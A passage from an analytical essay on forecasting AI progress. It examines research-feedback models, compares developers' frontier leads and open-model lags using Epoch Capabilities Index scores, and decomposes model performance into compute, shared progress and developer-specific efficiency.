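S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

where S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the tasks that remain. When f reaches one half, there are twice as many people for each of those tasks. The fraction f in turn rises with C times S, which METR defines as the effective compute of the best AI. If L is one company's staff, the equation describes a leader that learns nothing from its rivals. If L is everybody in the field, it describes researchers who all have access to the best AI and contribute to it. The forecaster chooses between these when filling in the series for L, and nothing in the algebra prevents a mixture.

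The AI Futures Model comes closest to following one actor, because it models a feedback loop in which a project's AI improves that project's own research. It uses projections of the "leading AI project's" compute and human workforce, and its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AGI project. After that, progress depends on "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, improving taste alone does not produce an explosion, because each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

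But the evidence for the capability side comes from the whole field. The model predicts when coding will be automated by extending METR's time-horizon trend, which includes AI models from many companies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) added results for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is the point at which "an AGI company" would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

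Kokotajlo thus changed a forecast about one company because of models from three companies. This doesn't affect the date if the question is when *some* company will get there, because the frontier is the right curve for that. It matters more for forecasting what happens afterwards. If part of the leader's past progress came from rivals' papers or from hiring their staff, then a model that attributes all of it to the leader's own researchers and computers overstates what the leader could do alone. The model also includes only one project, so it can't be used to measure a lead. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect any company to get as far ahead as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, but this was his own judgement and not a result of the model.

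*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, recommends independent stress-testing of influential forecasting models like these. The tests would include challenging core assumptions, varying inputs openly and comparing predictions with outcomes. Comparing predictions with outcomes will not detect a wrong assumption about sharing while the industry's structure stays the same, because the wrong model and the right one predict the same frontier. Testers would have to vary the assumption itself and see which conclusions change.

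### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This *self-sustaining acceleration*, as they call it, need not last and is weaker than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. They express the strength of each link in the feedback as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

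In their main calculation, all research inputs (people, experiments and AI researchers) combine into a single quantity, research effort. Better AI raises research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation. The paper estimates it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. For the last term, the paper uses the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the logarithm of training compute. Ten times more compute adds about 15 ECI points, and the paper assumes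 that a tenfold gain in efficiency does the same. If capability is the exponential of the ECI score, the last term is 15/ln 10, or about 6.5.

The condition then becomes 1 × (response of effort) × 6.5 > 1, so the response must be greater than about 0.15. This means one additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At exactly the threshold, a one-point improvement leads to 15% more effective research, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient and adds another point.

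Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic to gauge how close the industry is to the threshold. Their baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. The later Claude Opus 4.8 has an ECI score 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those points. Cunningham and colleagues consider even fourfold very likely an overestimate, but they also think the response per point has been rising, so an acceleration in the near future remains possible.

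The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because it depends on estimates of algorithmic progress and research effort. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when all parts of training are counted. Changing only that figure gives a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which is below 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

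The two percentages also describe different actors. The threshold comes mostly from field-wide data, such as the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, staff numbers at several companies and regressions over many developers' AI models. The 9% comes from one company's products and staff. Comparing them is fair if Anthropic is a typical firm and all firms speed up together, but misleading if only one firm speeds up. If the four equal laboratories in the earlier example share all their results without duplication, a 1% rise in one laboratory's effort increases the field's discoveries by only a quarter as much as a 1% rise at all four. If only that laboratory uses AI in its research, each ECI point would have to add about 60% to its effort, rather than 15%, for its AI to sustain an acceleration by itself.

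If the laboratory kept its discoveries private, the 15% threshold would apply to it again, because its own effort would now drive all of its progress. But it would also lose what it had been getting from the others, and at first it would move at a quarter of its former speed. It could meet the condition for acceleration while falling behind rivals that still shared. Whether and when it caught up would depend on how fast the rivals' AI was improving, which a condition on a single loop doesn't include.

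### Output as GDP and output as revenue

A fuller version of the paper's model adds money. Better AI increases output, Y, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues note that Y can be a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. The equations are the same in both cases, but the numbers that go into them can differ greatly.

Revenue can move from one firm to another without any growth in the total. Suppose four firms each earn $25 billion and one of them releases a better AI model that wins $10 billion of business from the rest. Its revenue rises by 40%, so its financial feedback looks strong, but the industry's total revenue hasn't changed and GDP may hardly have changed either. An analyst who used that 40% in a model of the whole economy would predict faster growth when customers had only changed supplier. An analyst who looked only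 at the flat total could make the opposite error and miss a firm whose revenue, chips and capability were all reinforcing each other at its rivals' expense.

The readings also differ on prices. In the single-firm reading, the paper notes, a growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much. If every AI company grows at once, they compete for the same factories and electricity, so the same extra revenue buys less. The financial loop may therefore be strong for a firm that grows alone but weak when all firms grow together.

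The model has only one Y, however, and no rival to lose customers or bid for chips. In its discussion, the paper warns that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large differences in power. That is a reasonable concern about compounding feedback, but the equations can't show how likely this outcome is, because they don't include a second developer.

The capability gap between firms could widen even if they fully shared their methods. The paper's appendix considers an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute. Suppose one firm has 100 units of compute, another has 10, and both can use the same methods. If efficiency rises from 10 to 100, the larger firm's capability goes from 1,000 to 10,000, while the smaller firm's stays at 100 because it lacks the compute to use the new methods. An analyst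 using an aggregate model could easily take the tenfold gain in the largest developer's score as evidence that everyone had advanced.

### What totals can still reveal

Aggregate data are still useful for questions about the field as a whole. Jones used them to reject a class of growth theories, because the relationship those theories predicted between research and growth did not appear in data from industrialised economies. In AI, if the frontier began to rise faster while compute and staff kept growing at a constant rate, that would be evidence that something was making research more productive. To attribute the change to feedback from AI, an analyst would have to assume that the number of laboratories, their relative sizes and the amount of sharing had stayed roughly the same, or measure how they had changed and adjust for it.

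A single equation is also accurate if every developer can use every discovery immediately, because the field then has just one stock of ideas. Similarly, economists have shown that under certain conditions a world of many trading countries grows exactly as one integrated economy would. Even then, total growth does not determine which country does what. Full sharing of methods likewise would not determine who owned the largest computers.

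Totals can also narrow the possibilities when combined with a few outside facts. Under the example's assumptions, if there are four equal laboratories and λ is 0.5, real research productivity lies between half and twice the fitted figure. With ten equal laboratories and the same λ, the fastest and slowest arrangements differ tenfold. Even without any of these assumptions, a frontier that stops rising shows that no developer in the data has set a new record, although one might have a better internal model.

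A sudden change in an industry's structure can reveal more. If four laboratories merged, kept all their staff and computers, and then progressed twice as fast, they had probably been sharing little. If they slowed down, their separate work had been worth more than the combined effort. The analyst would have to be confident that nothing else had changed at the same time, which is difficult in an industry where budgets can triple in a year.

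Kremer had an unusually clear case of this kind. Besides fitting a curve to world population, he compared societies that had no possible technological contact and found that those with larger initial populations had advanced faster. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his ranking, which puts the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. Kremer also noted that Britain fell behind Europe after the land bridge between them disappeared around 5500 BC. He knew how much contact the societies had because oceans separated them, and he had a separate record of technology for each one, neither of which he could have learned from the world total alone.

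## What released models show about leads and lags

The scores of AI developers' released models are the closest equivalent to Kremer's separate records of technology. Epoch AI publishes a table that lists each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), developer, country and release date. The July 2026 edition combines more than 50 benchmarks and covers 168 models released since the start of 2023. The comparison below treats each company as one actor and uses the best model it had released by the end of June 2026.

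| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind, at average pace | Months behind, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
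| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 7.4 |

The fifth column shows the gap in points divided by 14 points a year, the frontier's recent pace. The last column shows the time since the frontier first reached the developer's score.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was well within the margin of error, and the other six developers were roughly five to nine months behind. All eight scored within 10 points of each other, half the lead that firm A had over everyone else in the invented one-leader history. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a different index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta rather than Google as the third-ranked laboratory.

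### From points to months

The pace of 14 points a year is an estimate. A straight line between the record scores of September 2024 and April 2026 rises about 15 points a year, and using that pace would shorten Google's lag from 5.3 months to 5.0.

Errors in the scores matter more, because each point corresponds to 26 days. Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 152.5 to 163.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The intervals overlap, but part of the error cancels when the models are compared, because if the index overestimates the difficulty of a test that both took, both scores are too high.

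Epoch AI allows for this when it compares open-weight models with the frontier. It repeatedly samples its benchmark results at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the index from each sample and notes which model comes out ahead. An open model counts as having plausibly caught up with an old record-holder if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The open models' average gap is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that interval corresponds to a lag of 6 months to more than 9.

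The frontier also moves in steps, so the two columns of months can disagree. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scores 150.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 150.7, a difference of about two weeks at the average pace. But the frontier first passed 150.1 in October 2025, with GPT-5 Pro, and did not pass 150.7 until Gemini 3 Pro came out six weeks later. After a big jump, the date method can instead hide large differences in score. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6 in a single day in September 2024, so by date, a later model that scored 131 was exactly as far behind as one that scored 136, although more than four months of average progress separate them. For Anthropic, a gap of 0.3 points becomes a lag of more than two months by date, so points are a better guide when two developers are nearly level.

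A model's lag can also be measured either by how long after an earlier model it matched that model's capability, or by how recently the frontier passed its own score. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, an independent benchmark, and reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so, and by Epoch AI's dates it came out 16 months after GPT-4. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which had held the record until 20 June 2024, so on its release day it was only 33 days behind the frontier. The two figures differ because the frontier hardly moved during the year GPT-4 held the record, and Llama then passed several records at once.

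Percentages are a worse choice than points or months because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, considered a claim that the top model's lead over the rest had shrunk from 26% to 6%, and concluded that if so, AI was no longer a winner-take-all business. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 6.5% more than Kimi K2.6, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same lead would be 19%.

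### Countries and open models

When the actors are countries, the United States leads throughout. At the end of June 2026, the best Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, trailed by 8.1 points, or about seven months, similar to the average Chinese lag.

One Chinese release, DeepSeek-R1, came much closer. It scored 139.7 in January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI's o1 had taken the frontier past that level. Later Chinese models lagged further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking arrived 204 days after the frontier had passed its score, and Qwen3.7-Max arrived 182 days after. Judging the national gap by R1 alone would make it look far smaller than it usually is.

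A news brief, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that US and Chinese models had traded the lead several times. That claim is second-hand, and the lead on Epoch AI's index has never passed between US and Chinese models. The brief also puts a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-Omni, within three points of GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's scale, but in the July table Alibaba's strongest April release is eight points below GPT-5.4 Pro.

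The gaps between models could still look smaller on another kind of test. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a bank's research note, uses the Arena leaderboard, where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. After more than 3.5 million votes, the differences between first and tenth place are often too small to be statistically significant. Users comparing answers to everyday requests may not notice differences that are clear on hard mathematics or long programming tasks.

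Open models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, but Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service. Epoch AI first estimated that open models trailed by three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, and later found that they trailed by four months and 8 points in early 2026. Given the interval of 7 to 11 points, the one-point increase is too small to establish that the gap has widened.

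Several groups compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's ability to attack computer systems, both on narrow tasks and on longer exercises called "cyber ranges". In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) looked up the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high as GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index.

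| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 7 |
| ECI, by date | Just below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.9 |

The highest estimate is twice the lowest, for the same model on the same day. All four measure how long ago someone else reached GLM-5.2's level, not how much the best model has improved since. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index when Claude Fable 5 scored 60. That improvement matters in cybersecurity, where AISI observed some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most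 capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months was an improvement for open models, since its internal tests of earlier ones had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result, from October 2026, with GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, 6 to 7 months behind. The two groups use different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily grown again.

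Most of these figures probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares separate sets of public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. However, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret. According to the post, poor hosting may lower the scores and inflate the gap.

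Models that trail by half a year can still be harmful. In another report that Epoch AI lists, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A government concerned about that ability needs to know when open models acquired it, which cannot be determined from how far they trail the best closed model.

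### Seventeen leaders, eight changes of developer

The 17 changes at the top that The Decoder reported were changes of model, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give this sequence:

| Date | Record-setting model | Developer | ECI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.82 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.86 | 1.04 |
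| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.57 | 0.71 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.78 | 1.21 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.22 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.56 | 6.56 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.74 | 6.18 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.92 | 2.18 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.10 | 2.18 |
| June and August 2025 | o3-pro, then GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.90 |
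| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.48 | 0.48 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.43 | 2.95 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.72 | 1.29 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.55 | 0.83 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.85 | 0.30 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.91 | 2.06 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.29 | 3.38 |

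After GPT-4, 17 models beat the old record on 16 dates, with Anthropic and OpenAI both doing so on 5 February 2026. The leading developer changed eight times, or ten if Claude Opus 4.6 counts as having led for part of that day. Nearly half the new leaders were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models.

Even eight is a high count, because Epoch AI treats any increase as a new lead, however small. If a model has to beat the current leader by at least 2 points, the lead changes developer only four times, and Anthropic never holds it. With a threshold of 2.5 points, it changes only twice, when Google takes the lead in November 2025 and when OpenAI takes it back in March 2026. Both thresholds are smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score.

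One company can lead most of the time even when the leader changes often. Between GPT-4's release and the end of June 2026, OpenAI held the record on 86% of days, Anthropic on 10% and Google on 4%. These percentages don't measure the size of OpenAI's lead, which could have been a fraction of a point.

### Two ways to share out the credit

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the record rose by 35.5 points. If each rise is credited to the developer that set the new record, OpenAI made most of the progress, with 27.3 points (77%), compared with 5.1 for Google and 3.1 for Anthropic.

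The other way is to remove a developer's models from the table and see how far the frontier falls. Without OpenAI's models, the best score in April 2026 is 156.3, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That is 5.0 points below the actual frontier, or a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year. Measured by date, the loss is smaller, because the actual frontier had passed 156.3 only seven weeks earlier.

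The answers differ because the first method credits each rise entirely to whoever got there first, even if a rival would have got there a few weeks later. Removal counts only what nobody else had on the chosen date. Removing Google or Anthropic alone does not lower the April 2026 frontier. Together, the three removals account for 5.0 of the 35.5 points, and the other 30.5 would remain if any one of the three were removed.

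In the invented one-leader history, both methods give firm A all 20 points. In the turn-taking history, each firm gets 5 points for its record, but at the end only removing D lowers the frontier. A large gap between the two measures therefore suggests that a record-setter has close rivals. OpenAI's scores of 27.3 and 5.0 put it much closer to a frequent winner of close races than to a runaway leader, at least among released models.

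Removal has its own weakness when two developers are level. In June 2026, after Claude Fable 5 came out, removing OpenAI would have lowered the frontier by only 0.3 points, and removing Anthropic would have had no effect. Removing both would have lowered it by 6.2 points, to Google's level, so the two companies together mattered a great deal even though either could have replaced the other. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Starting from Google's level, OpenAI adds 6.2 points if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, an average of about 3.3. Anthropic's average is about 3.0.

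All versions of the removal calculation assume, implausibly, that the remaining developers would have scored exactly what they did. If we delete OpenAI's models, DeepSeek-R1 becomes the best model in the world in January 2025 and remains so until Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks later. But R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it appeared four months after OpenAI previewed its first such model. If OpenAI had not shown that the approach worked, DeepSeek might have taken longer or tried something else.

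The missing influence could be large. Suppose a third of the 30.5 points by which other developers rose above GPT-4's level depended on what they had learned from OpenAI. Without OpenAI, they would have lost another 10.2 points, and the frontier in April 2026 would have been 15.2 points lower, a loss of about 13 months of progress instead of four. The one-third share is invented, and we can't work out the real share from scores because they don't show who learned what from whom.

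The correction could also go the other way. If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers would have worked somewhere else, and its chips and customers would have gone to other companies. Some of its rivals might then have moved faster than they did.

### Release dates and revised scores

OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival was 1.6 points on 22 April 2026. It was 5.0 points the next day, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and 0.3 points on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Someone who measured the lead on just one of these dates could have reported either a close contest or a substantial advantage. When Epoch AI compares open and closed models, it avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day of the period.

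Record credit is just as sensitive to timing. If Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 22 April, one day before GPT-5.5 Pro, it would have earned 3.1 of the last 3.4 points. OpenAI's share of the total rise would have dropped from 77% to 68%, with no change in either company's technology.

Companies also announce models before they release them. Epoch AI's table gives 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date and 16 April 2025 as its release date. If o3 counts from December, Gemini 2.5 Pro never held the record, the number of changes of developer falls from eight to six, and OpenAI's share of the points rises to 83%. The system announced in December may have differed from the one released in April, so the later date is safer, though it understates how early OpenAI had something close to o3.

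Unreleased models could move the result in the other direction. Claude Mythos Preview existed in April 2026, and AISI found in testing that it was a large advance in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's table has no score for it. Epoch AI gives an index score only to models with results from at least four benchmarks. If Mythos Preview had a score above Claude Opus 4.7's, removing OpenAI would lower the April frontier by less than 5.0 points.

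Models' scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 points in the May 2026 edition to 161.3 in the July edition, an increase equal to seven weeks of average progress, although the model had not changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.6 to 155.1. In the May edition, Google held the record for two weeks between February and March 2026, but in the July edition Gemini 3.1 Pro never held it.

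Similarly, ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index by 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, but the July table reverses the order. A lead of a point or two is therefore too small to show which actor is ahead, and if most lead changes involve such small leads, counting them gives only weak evidence of close competition.

### Specialised models

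Open models lagged by four months on the general index, but by longer in some skills, such as cybersecurity, where the lag was 6 to 7 months. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which uses 60 photos from three builds, the lag was about seven months. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. These lags come from different periods, so timing may explain some of the difference between skills.

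Specialisation can also decide who holds the overall record. GPT-5.3 Codex, a version of OpenAI's model for programming, beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points on the day both came out. If we leave it out as too specialised, Anthropic leads for four weeks, until GPT-5.4 Pro. Each company is still credited with the same number of points, because OpenAI earns the 0.3 points in March instead of February, so record credit is less sensitive to this choice than the count of lead changes.

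Whether a specialised lead matters depends on the question. A firm that is three months behind overall but a year ahead in AI research might have the feedback Yudkowsky had in mind. Neither the general index nor the cybersecurity index would show that research lead.

### When tests run out of room

On any test with a maximum score, the scores of weak and strong models converge as both improve. Suppose a leader and a follower differ by one unit of α(C − D), the quantity inside the S-shaped curve behind the ECI. With the follower at 0 and the leader at 1, they score 50% and 73%. After both improve by 4 units, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. The difference in scores has shrunk from 23 percentage points to about 1, but the difference in capability has not changed. The leader now makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the follower, which could matter to someone using it for thousands of tasks.

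Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this into a general result. They compare a frontier developer, which spends exponentially more on training compute each year, with a "meek" developer, whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and shared algorithmic progress, so the effective compute of both grows, by a factor of b a year at the frontier and a smaller factor a for the follower. A measure of performance P is "meek" if

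P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as the years t go by, where C₀ is the effective compute that both start with. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers it. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming that its growth is reasonably smooth.

A benchmark marked out of 100 will therefore show the follower catching up eventually, no matter how much more the leader spends. Fogelson and colleagues note that the capability scale behind the ECI instead rises in step with the logarithm of compute, so on that scale the leader's advantage would keep growing. In their example, a software engineer who wants an AI to complete tasks of a fixed length without errors will soon find a cheap model good enough, while another who wants it to take on longer and longer tasks will always get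 more from the expensive one.

The lag in time can grow even while benchmark scores converge. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year and the follower's threefold. The follower then needs two years to grow ninefold, which the leader does in one. If they start level, the follower is one year behind after two years and two years behind after four. Both would by then score close to 100% on a saturated benchmark.

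At about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, the leader's ninefold annual growth in compute would add 14 points a year, which matches the frontier's recent pace. The follower would gain only 7 points a year. If the two started level in 2023, the follower would be more than 20 points and about 18 months behind by early 2026, but open models were actually only 8 points behind.

Developers of open models therefore can't have relied only on fixed budgets and improvements available to everyone. Their effective compute must have grown almost as fast as the leaders' did. They may have used much more training compute, found better methods of their own or learned from the closed models, and each would produce the same scores. An analyst has to know how much compute went into each model to tell these explanations apart.

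## Regressions that separate compute, shared methods and company methods

Figures for training compute help to separate explanations that fit the same scores. Mertens and colleagues gathered them for 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and ran a regression, a calculation that finds how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome. The actors are companies. The outcome is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. The equation is

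ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

- y is the score, and the left-hand side is its *log-odds*, which is 0 at a score of 50%. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds of a right answer.
- C is training compute, and β is what ten times more compute adds to the log-odds. The estimate is 0.79.
- δ is a constant for each of three periods. It stands for shared algorithmic progress.
- ν is a constant for each of ten major developers and for groups of smaller ones. It stands for developer-specific efficiency, or "secret sauce".
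- ε is whatever remains, which is specific to one model.

Statisticians call constants like δ and ν *fixed effects*. The regression estimates how far OpenAI's models score above or below what their compute and date would predict, compared with the models of small developers. It doesn't identify what OpenAI does differently.

The log-odds stretch out the top of the scale, which avoids the convergence near 100% that Fogelson and colleagues described.

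Most of the data come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and only 122 of the 809 models belong to the ten major developers. Many of the others are adaptations, since 770 leaderboard entries are built on 211 base models. The training data counted for an adapted model usually include those of its base model. If a small firm adapted one of Meta's Llama models, Meta had paid for most of the compute listed for that firm's entry.

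### Why models differ

The regression explains 52.6% of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models. Dividing this among compute, period and developer is awkward because the three overlap. For example, large companies train large models, so a model's developer and its compute both predict a high score. Mertens and colleagues used the Shapley value, this time treating the three factors, rather than companies, as the participants. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developers alone explain 30%, and both together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters the regression first and 20 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 30 points, and the developers' share is 20.

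| Sample | Compute | Developer | Shared progress | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 32% | about 18% | about 3% | 47% |
| 122 models from major developers | 45% | about 14% | about 5% | 36% |

The paper puts the developer share at 14% to 18% in one place and 14% to 34% in another. The lower range matches the two samples in the table. In the full sample, for example, compute accounts for 32 points of the explained variation and shared progress for about 3 of the remaining 20.6, which leaves about 18 for developers. Figures as high as 34% appear only when the 122 models are further split into the 61 larger and the 61 smaller ones.

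The higher figures deserve less weight. Even if all the companies were equally good, a regression on 61 models with six to nine developer constants would attribute 10% to 15% of the variation to developers on average, because each constant can fit chance differences in a few models. In the full sample, chance would contribute only about 1.5%.

Dividing any constant by β and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. Nvidia's constant is 1.41, so a small developer would need 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 61, times as much compute to match an Nvidia model of the same period. Microsoft's multiple is about 60 and DeepSeek's is 2.3. Differences within companies are nearly as large. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of ε used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for date and developer.

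The evidence is weakest for the companies that usually lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are estimated to be roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but none of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to more than 500 times the efficiency of small developers. The finding that some companies have a lasting advantage therefore rests mainly on firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft, whose models in the sample were mostly small.

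Developers' efficiency rankings also change with model size. In the smaller half of the major developers' models, Alibaba's Qwen group is the most efficient. In the larger half, it is near the bottom, and xAI and OpenAI are at the top. A regression that gives each company a single constant averages over these differences.

### The rise at the frontier

The Shapley shares describe differences among all the models in the sample. To measure progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds, and training compute rose about 5,000-fold.

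Over the same span, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, which added 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds. The 5,000-fold increase in compute added 0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 2.92. The shared gain alone would have raised Llama's score from 30% to 46%, while the extra compute alone would have raised it to 89%, higher than GPT-4.5 scored. OpenAI's constant is 0.3 higher than Meta's, but a model-specific term of −1.3 lowers the total, which would make GPT-4.5 inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

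The paper's headline claim is that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of frontier performance. It estimates the share at 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's performance level, and they depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The contributions to the rise in performance from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 don't depend on that choice, but they do depend on how much compute GPT-4.5 actually used.

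OpenAI has not published that number, and the study took its figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations from a third-party website's estimates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even the largest cluster, at full speed for the longest time, would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, the range is about 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶. That fits better with Epoch AI's list of notable models, in which xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first to exceed 10²⁶.

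On these figures, compute rose 160- to 720-fold rather than 5,000-fold, and with the same β it added between 1.7 and 2.3 to the log-odds. Compute is still the largest contribution, but it no longer exceeds the total rise in log-odds. GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also shrinks, to between −0.2 and −0.7.

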